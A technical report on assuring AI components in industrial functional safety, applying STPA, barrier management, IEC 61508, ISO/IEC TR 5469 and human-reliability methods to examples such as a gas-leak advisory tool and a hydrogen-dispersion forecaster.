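The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as a death, pollution or a leak of sensitive information. To count as a hazard in STPA, a state of the system must lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. In a training exercise on a chemical reactor, Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, lists death from toxic exposure and economic loss as the losses, and a toxic release and an inability to produce the chemical as the hazards.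 The gas plant can follow the same pattern:

- **L-1:** People die or are injured.
- **L-2:** The company loses production.
- **H-1:** Flammable gas builds up where it could ignite (L-1, L-2).
- **H-2:** The plant cannot deliver gas (L-2).

"The AI tool gives wrong advice" does not belong on the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas class such statements as possible causes of a hazard, and listing them too early makes it easy to overlook other causes. As a rule of thumb, they suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "flammable gas must not build up where it could ignite."

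The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. Managers set procedures for the operators. The operators send a shutdown command to the safety logic, which closes the valves. Detector readings and the tool's recommendation go back up to the control room. Each controller has a process model, usually called a mental model in people, which is its beliefs about the state of the system. The tool has no authority over the operators, so its recommendation is feedback or other information, not a command. Analysts may disagree on that label, but according to Leveson and Thomas, mislabeling usually has little effect because a later step examines faulty feedback anyway.

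In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe versions of each control action. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds. The table shows all four for the operator's shutdown command, with the constraint derived from each.

| Kind of unsafe control action | In the gas plant | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator does not start the shutdown while gas is building up (H-1) | The operator must start the shutdown while gas is building up |
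| Provided | The operator starts the shutdown when there is no leak (H-2) | The operator must not start the shutdown when there is no leak |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator starts the shutdown more than *T* seconds after the alarm, while gas is building up (H-1) | The operator must start the shutdown within *T* seconds of the alarm |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, since pushing the button has no duration | None |

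The context in each entry has to be the true state of the plant. "While gas is building up" is correct, but "when the operator wrongly believes that a detector is faulty" describes a cause and belongs in a later step. The handbook also leaves unknown values open at this stage, as in its example of an aircraft whose automatic brakes must engage within "TBD seconds" of touchdown. A mapping can leave *T* open in the same way.

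The fourth step is to work out why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a correct one might have no effect. This is where the AI tool comes in. Several scenarios could lead the operator not to start the shutdown:

- The tool's training data contain few real leaks, so it mistakes one for a detector fault, and the operator believes it.
- The tool is right, but its recommendation reaches the operator too late.
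- The tool and the detectors disagree, and the procedures do not specify which to follow.
- The operator pushes the button, but a valve does not close.

The third scenario resembles one in the handbook, where a flight crew sees a fault warning but leaves the brake controller on because the procedures do not include switching it off. In an MIT master's thesis, *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation*, Suzuki (2025) found a similar problem in plans for Japan's Tokaido high-speed line. Spoken instructions and signals could conflict and delay the driver's response without any component failing. A crosswalk would probably miss such a conflict, because each source of instructions could meet its own requirements.

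STPA also has weaknesses. Leveson and Thomas call its four categories of unsafe control action provably complete, but the entries in each category may not be, because someone still has to think of the night shift, the detector under maintenance and the second leak. *STPA Step 4* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to build scenarios, partly because new practitioners can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Even the same analysts may get different results when they repeat an analysis.

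STPA is also a worst-case method. An analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, and does not estimate how likely the action is. The resulting requirement has no failure rate, so it cannot establish whether a function needs SIL 1 or SIL 3. STPA does not show that the plant has complied with the law either. A duty to keep records for an authority may not correspond to any unsafe control action, so an analyst who works only from hazards could miss it.

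### Starting from the barriers

Norwegian offshore regulations already require companies to have barriers against major accidents. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (PSA, 2017), a memorandum from Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, describes barriers as measures that detect a developing accident, stop it from getting worse or limit the damage. They supplement safe design and are meant for when something has gone wrong.

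A barrier function is the job that a barrier does, such as limiting a gas leak. It is carried out by three kinds of barrier element: technical elements are equipment, organisational elements are people with defined roles and competence, and operational elements are the actions those people must take. PSA summarises this as "who does what with which equipment". In the gas plant, the control-room operator starts the shutdown with the button, the safety logic and the valves. This description gives more detail than Article 14(4)(d) because it identifies a person, an action and a set of equipment.

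*Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, shows how to divide a barrier function into smaller ones. Those that equipment performs by itself are called safety functions, and those that people perform or take part in are called safety-critical tasks. For the gas leak, detecting gas and closing valves are safety functions, and deciding to shut down is a safety-critical task. The two kinds depend on each other. In SINTEF's example, an operator in the control room injects methanol to keep equipment from clogging, which works only if the on-screen button and the valves in the field also work.

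Definitions vary even within this industry. PSA uses "operational barrier element" for the action a person takes, while SINTEF uses it for a written or electronic description of that action, and only if someone needs the description on the spot. Anyone who uses the term in a mapping has to specify whose definition they are following, or one engineer will look for a response time and another for a checklist.

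Ringstad and colleagues, whose Equinor paper proposes bringing AI into this system, distinguish three roles that it can have:

| Role of the AI application | Example in the gas plant | Where the main requirement falls |
|---|---|---|
| Technical barrier element | It shuts down equipment by itself | The AI application |
| Factor that affects technical elements | It looks for early signs that a valve is deteriorating | The valve and its maintenance |
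| Factor that affects a safety-critical task | It helps operators diagnose a leak during a flood of alarms | The operator's task |

The examples in the table are adapted from Ringstad and colleagues, and the last column is inferred from their scheme. The gas-leak tool has the last of these roles, so the plant has to show that operators who use the tool still carry out their task well enough, rather than that the tool would be reliable enough to shut the plant down.

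A tool documented as advisory in effect decides when the plant shuts down if operators always follow its recommendation. The plant could check for this by recording how often operators depart from the recommendation, especially when it is wrong. If they almost never do, the tool needs the same evidence as a technical barrier element.

Barrier management also requires a verifiable performance requirement for each element. PSA suggests requirements on competence, training and drills for a person, and a response time and a description of how to carry it out for an action. In its audits, PSA found that companies had identified the human contribution to barriers only to a limited extent and had concentrated on equipment. A company with this habit could easily add an AI tool to its equipment list without revising the operator's task.

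Companies should also know which factors affect each element and when they cannot expect it to work. PSA's example is weather that prevents the launch of a rescue boat. Ringstad and colleagues list factors that would apply to an AI tool, including gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, operators who trust the tool too much or too little, confusion about responsibilities, and loss of skill in tasks it takes over. In the gas plant, these factors can go into the analysis of the operator's task. For example, an operator who has relied on the tool for two years may be slower to diagnose a leak without it.

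For the gas-leak tool, the barrier method is most useful for checking whether barriers are independent. Havtil, as the Norwegian authority is now called, says in its guideline to the regulations that a single fault should not be able to impair several important barriers. If the tool also filters the alarms, so that operators see only those it classifies as real, one error in the tool would hide both the leak and the information an operator needs to notice the error. The remedy is to send the detector readings to the operator by a path that bypasses the tool.

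Ordinary reliability calculations would probably overlook this. SINTEF notes that engineers have traditionally modelled failures with a shared cause only for technical systems. Here, the shared cause affects both a technical system and a person.

Barrier management is less useful for accidents that nobody has defined in advance, because it starts from known situations such as a gas leak or a ship on a collision course. Like STPA, it also misses legal duties that are unrelated to an accident. Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge that applying Equinor's version will take more work on practical tools and methods.

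### One entry from demand to evidence

Together, the three methods produce an entry that an inspector could use. Article 14 sets the requirement, STPA identifies the hazard and the unsafe action, and barrier management adds the person, the equipment and the need for independence.

| Field | Entry for the gas-leak tool |
|---|---|
| General demand | The overseer can intervene (Article 14(4)(d)) |
| Hazard | Flammable gas builds up where it could ignite |
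| Unsafe action | The operator does not start the shutdown in time, because the tool has blamed a detector fault |
| Requirement | The operator starts the shutdown within *T* seconds of the alarm, even if the tool recommends carrying on. Detector readings reach the operator without passing through the tool |
| Owner | Operations manager for the operator's task, control-system engineer for the separate path, tool provider for the display |
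| Acceptance criterion | In simulated leaks with wrong advice, the share of late or missing shutdowns is no higher than *p* |
| Evidence | Simulator results from every shift, a test of the separate path with the tool switched off, and repeat tests after each change to the tool |

The plant can work out *T* from its own data. Let *t*₁ be the time from the start of the leak until the gas becomes dangerous, *t*₂ the time until the alarm appears on the screen, and *t*₃ the time from the push of the button until the valves have closed. The operator then has at most

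*T* = *t*₁ − *t*₂ − *t*₃

seconds, minus a safety margin. If the result is shorter than a person can manage, better training will not help, and the shutdown has to be automatic. In that case, "the overseer can intervene" is the wrong requirement for this hazard, which is something a crosswalk would never reveal. The value of *p* is harder to set, because it depends on how much of the plant's risk reduction can rest on a person.

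The simulated cases should also include real detector faults, with a separate limit on unnecessary shutdowns. Otherwise, operators could pass the test by shutting the plant down at every alarm.

The owner field often determines whether anything gets done. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology*, used STPA to study software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including tools that support clinical decisions. They found seven systemic causes of recurring weaknesses, including clinical rules without a clear owner and feedback that arrived late or that nobody used. In the gas plant, the operator carries out the task but cannot arrange simulator time or change the display, so the owner has to be someone who can.

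### How to record partial matches and gaps

Most rows in such a mapping will be partial, and a tick or the word "covered" hides this. A workable rule has four parts:

1. Give every demand and every hazard at least one row, even if it has no match.
2. In each row, record the relation, the rationale and the edition of both documents.
3. If a match is partial, describe the overlap in words and move the remainder to a row of its own, with an owner.
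4. Close a row only when its requirement has an acceptance criterion and evidence that meets it.

Under this rule, "intersects with" never counts as coverage. Scarfone and colleagues similarly say that software can convert "equal" or "subset of" into a support relation automatically, but an expert has to review an "intersects with" entry again because it does not show what overlaps.

For the same reason, analysts should compare each pair of documents directly rather than chain partial matches together. Suppose Article 14 overlaps with a clause in the NIST framework, and that clause overlaps with one in IEC 61511. If the first overlap concerns training and the second concerns record keeping, Article 14 and the IEC 61511 clause may have nothing in common.

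Applied to the gas-leak tool, the rule gives rows like these:

| Row | Relation (functional) | Overlap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(d) and the manual shutdown function | Intersects with | A way to act against the tool's advice | Closed for the button if its records meet SIL 2; remainder moved to the next row |
| Recognising wrong advice and acting in time | No relationship with any existing plant requirement | None | Open until *T* and *p* have values and the operators pass the test |
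| Article 14(4)(e) and the manual shutdown function | No relationship | None, despite the shared idea of stopping | Gap: operators need a way to switch off the tool and return to the plain alarm list |
| Proof test of the shutdown function | No relationship with Article 14 | None | Required by the sector standard only |

It is safer for the plant to derive the requirements from hazards and barriers first, and then go through the AI Act line by line to find duties that are still missing. If the plant starts with the crosswalk, it tends to consider only what the existing clauses cover, and may leave out a hazard that appears in neither document.

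## Can a functional safety standard accept an AI component?

The gas-leak tool only advised an operator, so the plant could leave its shutdown logic alone. Accepting an AI component is harder when it carries out the safety function itself, as with a neural network that watches a metal press through a camera and stops it when someone comes too close. IEC 61508 can easily set a target for such a component. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points out that engineers treat a control system as a black box when they determine its safety integrity level (SIL), so its contents don't matter at that stage. The difficulty is in showing that a neural network meets the target.

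### What the standards took for granted

IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from wear and chance, as when a relay sticks after ten years, and engineers estimate their rate from past data. Systematic failures have a definite cause, such as a wrong specification or a coding mistake. Conventional software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Developers deal with them through working methods rather than failure-rate estimates. They write a complete specification, trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and keep the program simple enough for a reviewer to predict what it will do.

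A trained neural network doesn't fit this scheme. Developers choose its structure, but the training process sets its parameters, often millions of them, from examples. The specification is incomplete because nobody can list every way a person might appear in front of a press, such as crouching, carrying a box or half hidden by a forklift. A reviewer who inspects the finished network finds numbers that don't correspond to any particular requirement. Tests that exercise every line of code are informative for conventional software, but not for a neural network, which typically performs the same multiplications on every image. One picture can therefore exercise nearly all the code without showing whether the network recognises a person lying down.

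The network's mistakes are also hard to classify as systematic or random. They look systematic because a network with fixed parameters will usually make the same mistake whenever it gets the same image. But there is no faulty line of code to correct, and the mistakes occur at a certain rate over thousands of varied images, as random failures do.

### The entry on AI in IEC 61508-3

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI in Part 3, which covers software. Table A.2 of that part lists techniques for software architecture with a recommendation for each SIL, and row 5 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Braband and Schäbe report that it is marked "not recommended" for SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1 the entry is neutral, according to *AI at work* (2021). The table is in an annex that IEC (2010) labels normative, so it is part of the standard's requirements. A developer may still use a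 technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it in the safety plan and getting the assessor's agreement.

Row 5 refers specifically to AI for "fault correction". Part 7 describes this as AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications", which sounds more like a 1980s expert system than a trained network. Braband and Schäbe take the row to mean AI that repairs a control system while it runs, which would make the system unpredictable. The next row, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same rating for the same levels. On their reading, the objection behind row 5 doesn't apply to AI that is part of the control function from the beginning, because such AI is a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault.

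Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, take the row to cover AI in general and conclude that IEC 61508 practically forbids it in many critical infrastructures. They trace the reasons to row 5 of Table C.2, which links techniques to the properties that software should have. AI may make it harder to achieve:

- correctness with respect to the software safety requirements
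- freedom from intrinsic design faults
- simplicity and understandability
- predictable behaviour
- a design that people can verify and test.

The narrow reading fits the text better, since the row's title restricts it to fault correction. But it doesn't help a developer much, because the properties in Table C.2 are desirable in any safety software, and a neural network has trouble with most of them whether or not row 5 applies. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by likening training to dynamic reconfiguration, and holds that machine learning of this kind cannot directly meet the functional safety standards. Deleting row 5 would therefore remove an obstacle, but developers would still lack the necessary evidence.

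Braband and Schäbe give the cross-reference in row 5 as C.3.12, but the explanation they quote is numbered C.3.9, as it is in the 2010 edition. Anyone who cites the row in a mapping should check the reference.

The railway software standard has a comparable entry, listing AI and machine learning in row 13 of its Table A.3. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, that row is neutral for software with "basic integrity", a category below SIL 1, and the responsible working group plans to add guidance on uses that are not safety-critical. Sovrano and Masetti found no mention of AI in the car standard ISO 26262, and took this to mean that the standard allows it. But this leaves an assessor with no criteria to assess AI against, and the car industry has since produced a separate document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800.

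### Giving the AI part of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe propose accepting that an AI component errs at some rate and counting its errors. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the whole function then has to include both hardware failures and AI errors. Their example, a classifier that sorts objects by a single measurement, is easy to adapt to gas leaks.

Suppose that harmless readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in arbitrary units, and that readings from real leaks have mean *m* = 5 and standard deviation σ = 1. The classifier reports a leak when the reading is above *z* = 2. The chance that it misses a real leak is

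β = Φ((*z* − *m*)/σ) = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135,

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If the rest of the shutdown function has a PFD of 0.005, the total is about 0.0064, which is within the SIL 2 band. The price is a false alarm on about 2.3% of harmless readings.

If the leaks in the training data were slightly stronger than those in this plant, where the true mean is 4.5, the chance of a miss would rise to Φ(−2.5) ≈ 0.0062 and the total to 0.0112, which is only SIL 1. This would happen without any component breaking or anyone changing the software. Braband and Schäbe therefore insist that training data must represent the place where the system will work. They call their example academic because it assumes that the shape of the distributions is known, but no one knows it for camera images.

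Operating experience could in principle replace this analysis, but collecting enough of it takes too long. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe give a figure of 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one machine. By the same statistics, a continuously running SIL 2 function, which may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours, needs about 3 million failure-free hours, or almost three and a half years with a hundred identical machines. If the developer retrains the network during that time, the hours collected so far may no longer count.

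*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that rules for selecting safety measures by SIL can hardly be adopted for machine learning. It proposes that developers instead argue, case by case, that the measures they have chosen are sufficient.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI components

The most detailed official attempt to fit AI into functional safety is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as an Indian national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

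TR 5469 first classifies AI into six usage levels, according to where it is in relation to the safety function. This report adds the examples for A1, B1 and B2 in the table below.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network stops a press when it detects a person |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | Diagnostics within the system |
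| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only during development, with no automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | AI that changes how often the safety function has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A program confined to a sandbox |

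The second question is how far existing standards can cover the technology. Developers can build and review a Class I component entirely with existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula is Class I if an engineer has set its parameters by hand. For Class II, existing standards cover part of what is needed and additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. One component can contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model that uses them is more likely to be Class II or III.

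The two answers combine as follows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply an appropriate set of requirements, including additional methods | No adequate methods known |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the component must finish learning before it goes into use. It can keep learning in operation only at level D.

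The table gives less guidance than it seems to. The Class II entry is the same from A1 to C, so developers must work out how much more evidence to provide for a network that stops a press than for a tool that suggests test cases. The table also doesn't include SILs. The distinction between Class II and Class III is partly circular, since a developer knows that a component is in Class II only after finding methods that reduce its risk sufficiently, and an assessor would want to check whether they do.

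To find the methods, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, finds methods that support them and sets acceptance criteria. For the press, one property of the first stage might be that the images cover every kind of lighting and work clothing in the factory, and the criterion might be a minimum number of images for each combination. The developer then has to argue that meeting all the criteria keeps the risk tolerable.

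An annex goes through the software tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and comments on how each technique applies to AI. This is a mapping of the kind described earlier, with many partial matches. Most of the testing techniques carry over. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, is hardly possible for a whole AI system. The annex illustrates the difficulty of tracing requirements with a car that must detect every pedestrian, including someone in a wheelchair, since the full range of cases is hard to define. It also notes that some existing standards make person detection more manageable by breaking it down into measurements with a stated tolerance.

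### A conventional supervisor around the AI

According to TR 5469, an architecture that can tolerate a failure is preferable to relying only on a better AI model. One option is to add a monitor and a simple backup. If the monitor detects inputs unlike the training data or outputs outside known bounds, it hands control to a conventional controller or switches the power off. The monitor may miss wrong outputs that come with no sign of uncertainty, which TR 5469 describes as common among classifiers. Another option is to run several networks and combine their outputs by voting, which helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

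The third option is a non-AI supervisor that calculates which outputs are acceptable in the current situation and restricts the AI component to that range. The AI component can then search for the best action within the limits, while the supervisor keeps the system out of danger and meets the SIL.

A driverless warehouse truck shows how this can work. An AI component chooses the truck's speed, and the hazard is a collision with a wall. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the braking deceleration. The truck can still stop in time as long as

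*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) ≥ 0.

With *b* = 2 m/s², the truck needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s and 4 metres from 4 m/s. A fixed braking distance of 1 metre would let a fast truck hit the wall, while 4 metres would keep a slow truck out of much of the warehouse. The supervisor should therefore calculate *h* continuously and brake when it falls to a small safety margin. Control engineers call *h* a barrier function. TR 5469 recommends this approach for systems that don't respond instantly, where a fixed limit on the output is usually unsuitable.

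The guarantee is only as reliable as the value of *b*. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles, so the engineer has to assume a poor floor or measure the actual one. Limits can also be too cautious. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make the AI component behave just like the limiter, which leaves no reason to install the component.

A supervisor also needs a way to detect danger without the AI. Conventional sensors can easily measure distance and speed, but a supervisor for the network that monitors the press would have to locate the person, which is the network's own task. The factory could install a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the press when interrupted, but then the light curtain provides the safety and the network adds little.

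TR 5469 also allows a human supervisor, but cautions that the supervisor may not reduce the risk enough and may even add to it. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because the car seems to be driving too carefully. Working out how much of the risk reduction an operator can provide takes a separate calculation.

### A hydrogen tool at level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the classification to a tool for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4% to 75%. If sensors inside the ship detect 4%, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Shutdowns are costly, so the tool is meant to warn operators early enough to slow the fuelling or turn on ventilation.

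The tool first uses seven small neural networks to estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. The data came from 22 experiments and 10 computer simulations of hydrogen released into a channel 5.8 metres long.

The shutdown function runs on conventional logic with its own sensors. The tool receives only a copy of the readings and cannot operate a valve, so it isn't part of the safety function, which rules out levels A1 and A2. It isn't a development tool either, which rules out B1 and B2. The choice between C and D depends on whether the tool can affect the shutdown indirectly. Flehmig and colleagues argue that it can't, because the shutdown will still occur automatically at 4% if the tool or its monitoring fails. They therefore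 choose level D, but present this as their own interpretation of TR 5469. They think data-driven models cannot achieve the failure rates required of a safety function, which is a good reason to keep their model advisory.

This reasoning holds for the electronics but is less convincing for the whole system. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the hydrogen tool's purpose is to lower that rate.

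The effect could also go the other way. Suppose a leak reaches 4% once in five years without the tool, and the shutdown has a PFD of 0.005. The shutdown fails when needed about once in 1,000 years (0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 a year). If operators come to rely on the tool and respond late to leaks it has underestimated, leaks might reach 4% twice as often. The shutdown would then fail when needed about once in 500 years, even though every part of it is as reliable and independent as before.

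Operators can also start the shutdown by hand. They might do so when they see the readings climb, before 4% is reached, but they could decide to wait if the forecast is reassuring. The forecast is most likely to be falsely reassuring when the leak is large. Flehmig and colleagues report severe underestimates for leaks above 1 gram per second, which were rare in the training data, and acknowledge that the tool would underestimate the hazard of the most severe leaks. Forecasts based on the estimated leak size were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen, compared with a flammability limit of 4%, though the error may be smaller near that limit because the average includes much higher concentrations. Their safeguards are a monitor for unusual inputs, a warning when the seven networks disagree and, as a last resort, the automatic shutdown.

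It would be more accurate to classify the tool separately for each function it might affect. It is at level D for the automatic shutdown logic, and at level C for the manual shutdown, the demand rate and the ventilation that operators turn on in response to a forecast. Level D is enough if the ship's safety calculation takes no credit for anything the operators do and assumes a pessimistic demand rate. Otherwise, the developers need to determine the technology class, find suitable methods and rule out learning in operation, which level D would have allowed. They would also need evidence of how the tool affects operators, which the study did not test. A simulator trial of large leaks, with and without the tool, could measure this.

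By the same argument, the gas-leak tool described earlier cannot be at level D, because an operator in that plant starts the shutdown by hand and the tool's advice affects whether they do.

### Controllers that keep learning

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (*Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*), Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 is based on too narrow a picture of AI. Ladkin quotes a passage that describes an AI system as a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model, for example to make a prediction. In that picture, existing standards can often deal with the algorithm.

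Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. NASA fitted a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that helped the pilot fly normally when some control surfaces weren't working. In Ladkin's analysis, the network is in the controller itself. The controller sends commands to the control surfaces, the aircraft moves, and the sensors feed the result back. The output is a command rather than a prediction, and a wrong command can cause a crash. An assessor therefore can't treat the controller as ordinary software with a separate store of knowledge attached.

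The published wording of TR 5469, which differs from the passage Ladkin quotes, partly answers this. It describes an AI model together with its parameters. Existing standards can cover the code that implements the model, but the parameters hold what the model has learned and need other methods. The flight controller fits this description reasonably well.

The objection remains strong for controllers that learn while running, as some adaptive flight controllers do. Such a controller would be at level A1, where TR 5469 allows only learning that is complete before use, so the classification offers no way to approve it. The restriction is reasonable because each adjustment moves the controller further from the version engineers tested, but it supports Ladkin's conclusion that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive control.

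Ladkin also suggests a useful way to decide how much evidence is necessary. If other software queries an AI model, the analyst should identify the queries the model will receive and show that it answers them accurately. An adaptive controller has to be accurate for every input within its operating limits, so it requires much more evidence.

### From guidance to requirements

ISO and IEC are developing the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 to succeed TR 5469. Part 1 is to contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still cite the specification as a draft. Once Part 1 is published, an assessor will be able to check a component against its requirements, which isn't possible with TR 5469 because it has none. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, since, as Ladkin notes,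 courts also take purely informative standards documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

The revision of IEC 61508 may change row 5. TR 5469 reports that the rows on AI and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions, in line with the work of the group that produced TR 5469. The third edition also clarifies how its scope relates to AI. Until it is published, the 2010 entry stands. Sovrano and Masetti expected the EU to harmonise IEC 61508 or replace it by 2024, and thought this would probably open critical infrastructure to AI, but the 2010 edition is still current. Even if the row became more permissive, developers would still have to show that a particular network meets SIL 2. For now, a mapping should cite "IEC 61508-3:2010, Table A.2, row 5" in full and set a date for checking it again.

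In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It gives high-level principles on applying existing safety engineering to AI, on human and organisational factors, and on the architecture, life cycle and documentation of AI systems. These topics overlap with those in TR 5469, so the paper can help an operator decide what to cover in a safety submission. It does not replace the three countries' licensing rules, and an operator still has to agree with its own regulator on what evidence is enough.

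## How much can a human overseer count for in a safety calculation?

If a plant relies on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, its safety calculation needs a figure for how often that person will fail. Process plants already use one for control-room operators who respond to alarms. Unless the company does a much fuller assessment, it can assume the operator cuts the frequency of an accident by a factor of ten at most.

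### Layers of protection

This limit is part of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which engineers use to check whether a plant has enough safeguards and to choose the SIL of any it still needs. They estimate how often an initiating event, such as a leak or a stuck valve, occurs and multiply that frequency by the PFD of each layer that could stop the accident. Then they compare the result with a target. If a leak occurs once every ten years and two layers each fail once in ten demands, the accident would happen about once in 1,000 years.

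The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, a talk from the laboratory of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Chambers (2016) adds that each layer must be able to prevent the accident by itself. A layer that relies on an operator must therefore include detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. Chambers says companies often claim credit for a person who only detects the hazard.

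HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors updated in 2020, counts an alarm and the operator's response as a low-integrity function if the claimed probability of failure on demand is 0.1 or higher. A company that claims a larger risk reduction has to treat them as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511.

The limit covers the whole chain of sensor, alarm display, operator and final equipment, according to the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance issued after the 2005 explosion and fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Suppose a SIL 2 stop button has a 0.005 probability of failing on demand and the operator fails to press it in one demand out of ten. The two together fail with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.995 ≈ 0.105, and upgrading the button to SIL 3 would make almost no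 difference.

A company that wants to claim a failure probability below 0.1 must show that the function meets SIL 1, using error probabilities for observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. The Process Safety Leadership Group also supports a recommendation in the industry guide EEMUA 191 that companies should not claim SIL 2 or higher for any function that includes an operator's response. An older HSE technical page gives 0.1 as the typical figure and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care, and describes EEMUA 191 as allowing SIL 1 or 2. That page was written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, so a mapping should follow the stricter reading.

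### What the operator needs

Even the factor of ten has conditions. In a simple LOPA, the operator's layer gets no credit if it shares a sensor, display, person or valve with another layer or with the cause of the accident. Chambers says HSE would also reject a claim if the operator had competing demands on their time. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, a 2026 conference paper by process safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello, rules out operators who caused the problem themselves. Whatever led to the first error, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be affecting them.

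The operator also needs enough time between the alarm and the point when it is too late to act, which is the interval *T* in the earlier gas-leak requirement. Bridges and colleagues usually want more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if the operator has to go out into the plant. A fast gas leak would leave far less time than either.

The Process Safety Leadership Group shows how to build such a response time into the equipment. In its example, a tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so a five-minute response requires room for 100 cubic metres, or 20 cm of height. The operator's alarm therefore goes off 20 cm below the level at which an automatic trip stops the flow.

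The alarm must be clear, high-priority and easy to pick out among many others. The correct response must be in the operating instructions, and operators must practise it. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for a decision in a simple process and ten in a complex one, but they give no credit for diagnosing a novel fault. Recognising a mistake that an AI tool has never made before is similar to diagnosing a novel fault.

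Someone who reviews AI output is a checker, and the Process Safety Leadership Group grades checkers by how much they depend on the person whose work they check. At the lowest level of dependence, the check is well separated from the original work and designed to expose errors. At the highest, there is no good reason to expect the checker to notice anything the first person missed. An operator who sees only the AI tool's conclusion, without the detector readings, would be at the highest level. The group advises companies to claim no risk reduction from a check they cannot justify.

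### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to make a particular error in a given task. The analyst breaks the task into steps, starts from a general error probability for each type of step, and adjusts it for conditions such as poor labels, inexperience or time pressure. Established methods include HEART and THERP, both of which require specialist training.

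The same analysis covers errors that start accidents. If an operator opens a routing valve once a week and has a 0.01 chance of choosing the wrong one each time, the expected number of errors is 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 a year, or about one every two years.

For alarm responses, Bridges and colleagues offer a quicker calculation, adapted from the SPAR-H method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005. It starts from a baseline error rate of 0.0008 and applies a practice factor,

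PF = (250/*n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n*/1000)²,

where *n* is the number of times a year that the operator practises the response or carries it out for real. For *n* = 1, the factor is about 27.5, which gives an error probability of 0.022. The analyst then applies multipliers for poor conditions:

| Condition | Multiplier | Result with one practice a year |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions nominal | 1 | 0.022 |
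| Slight fatigue, normal in the industry | 2 | 0.044 |
| Dull task that needs full attention for over 45 minutes | 5 | 0.11 |
| Barely adequate time | 10 | 0.22 |
| Missing or misleading display | 20 | 0.44 |

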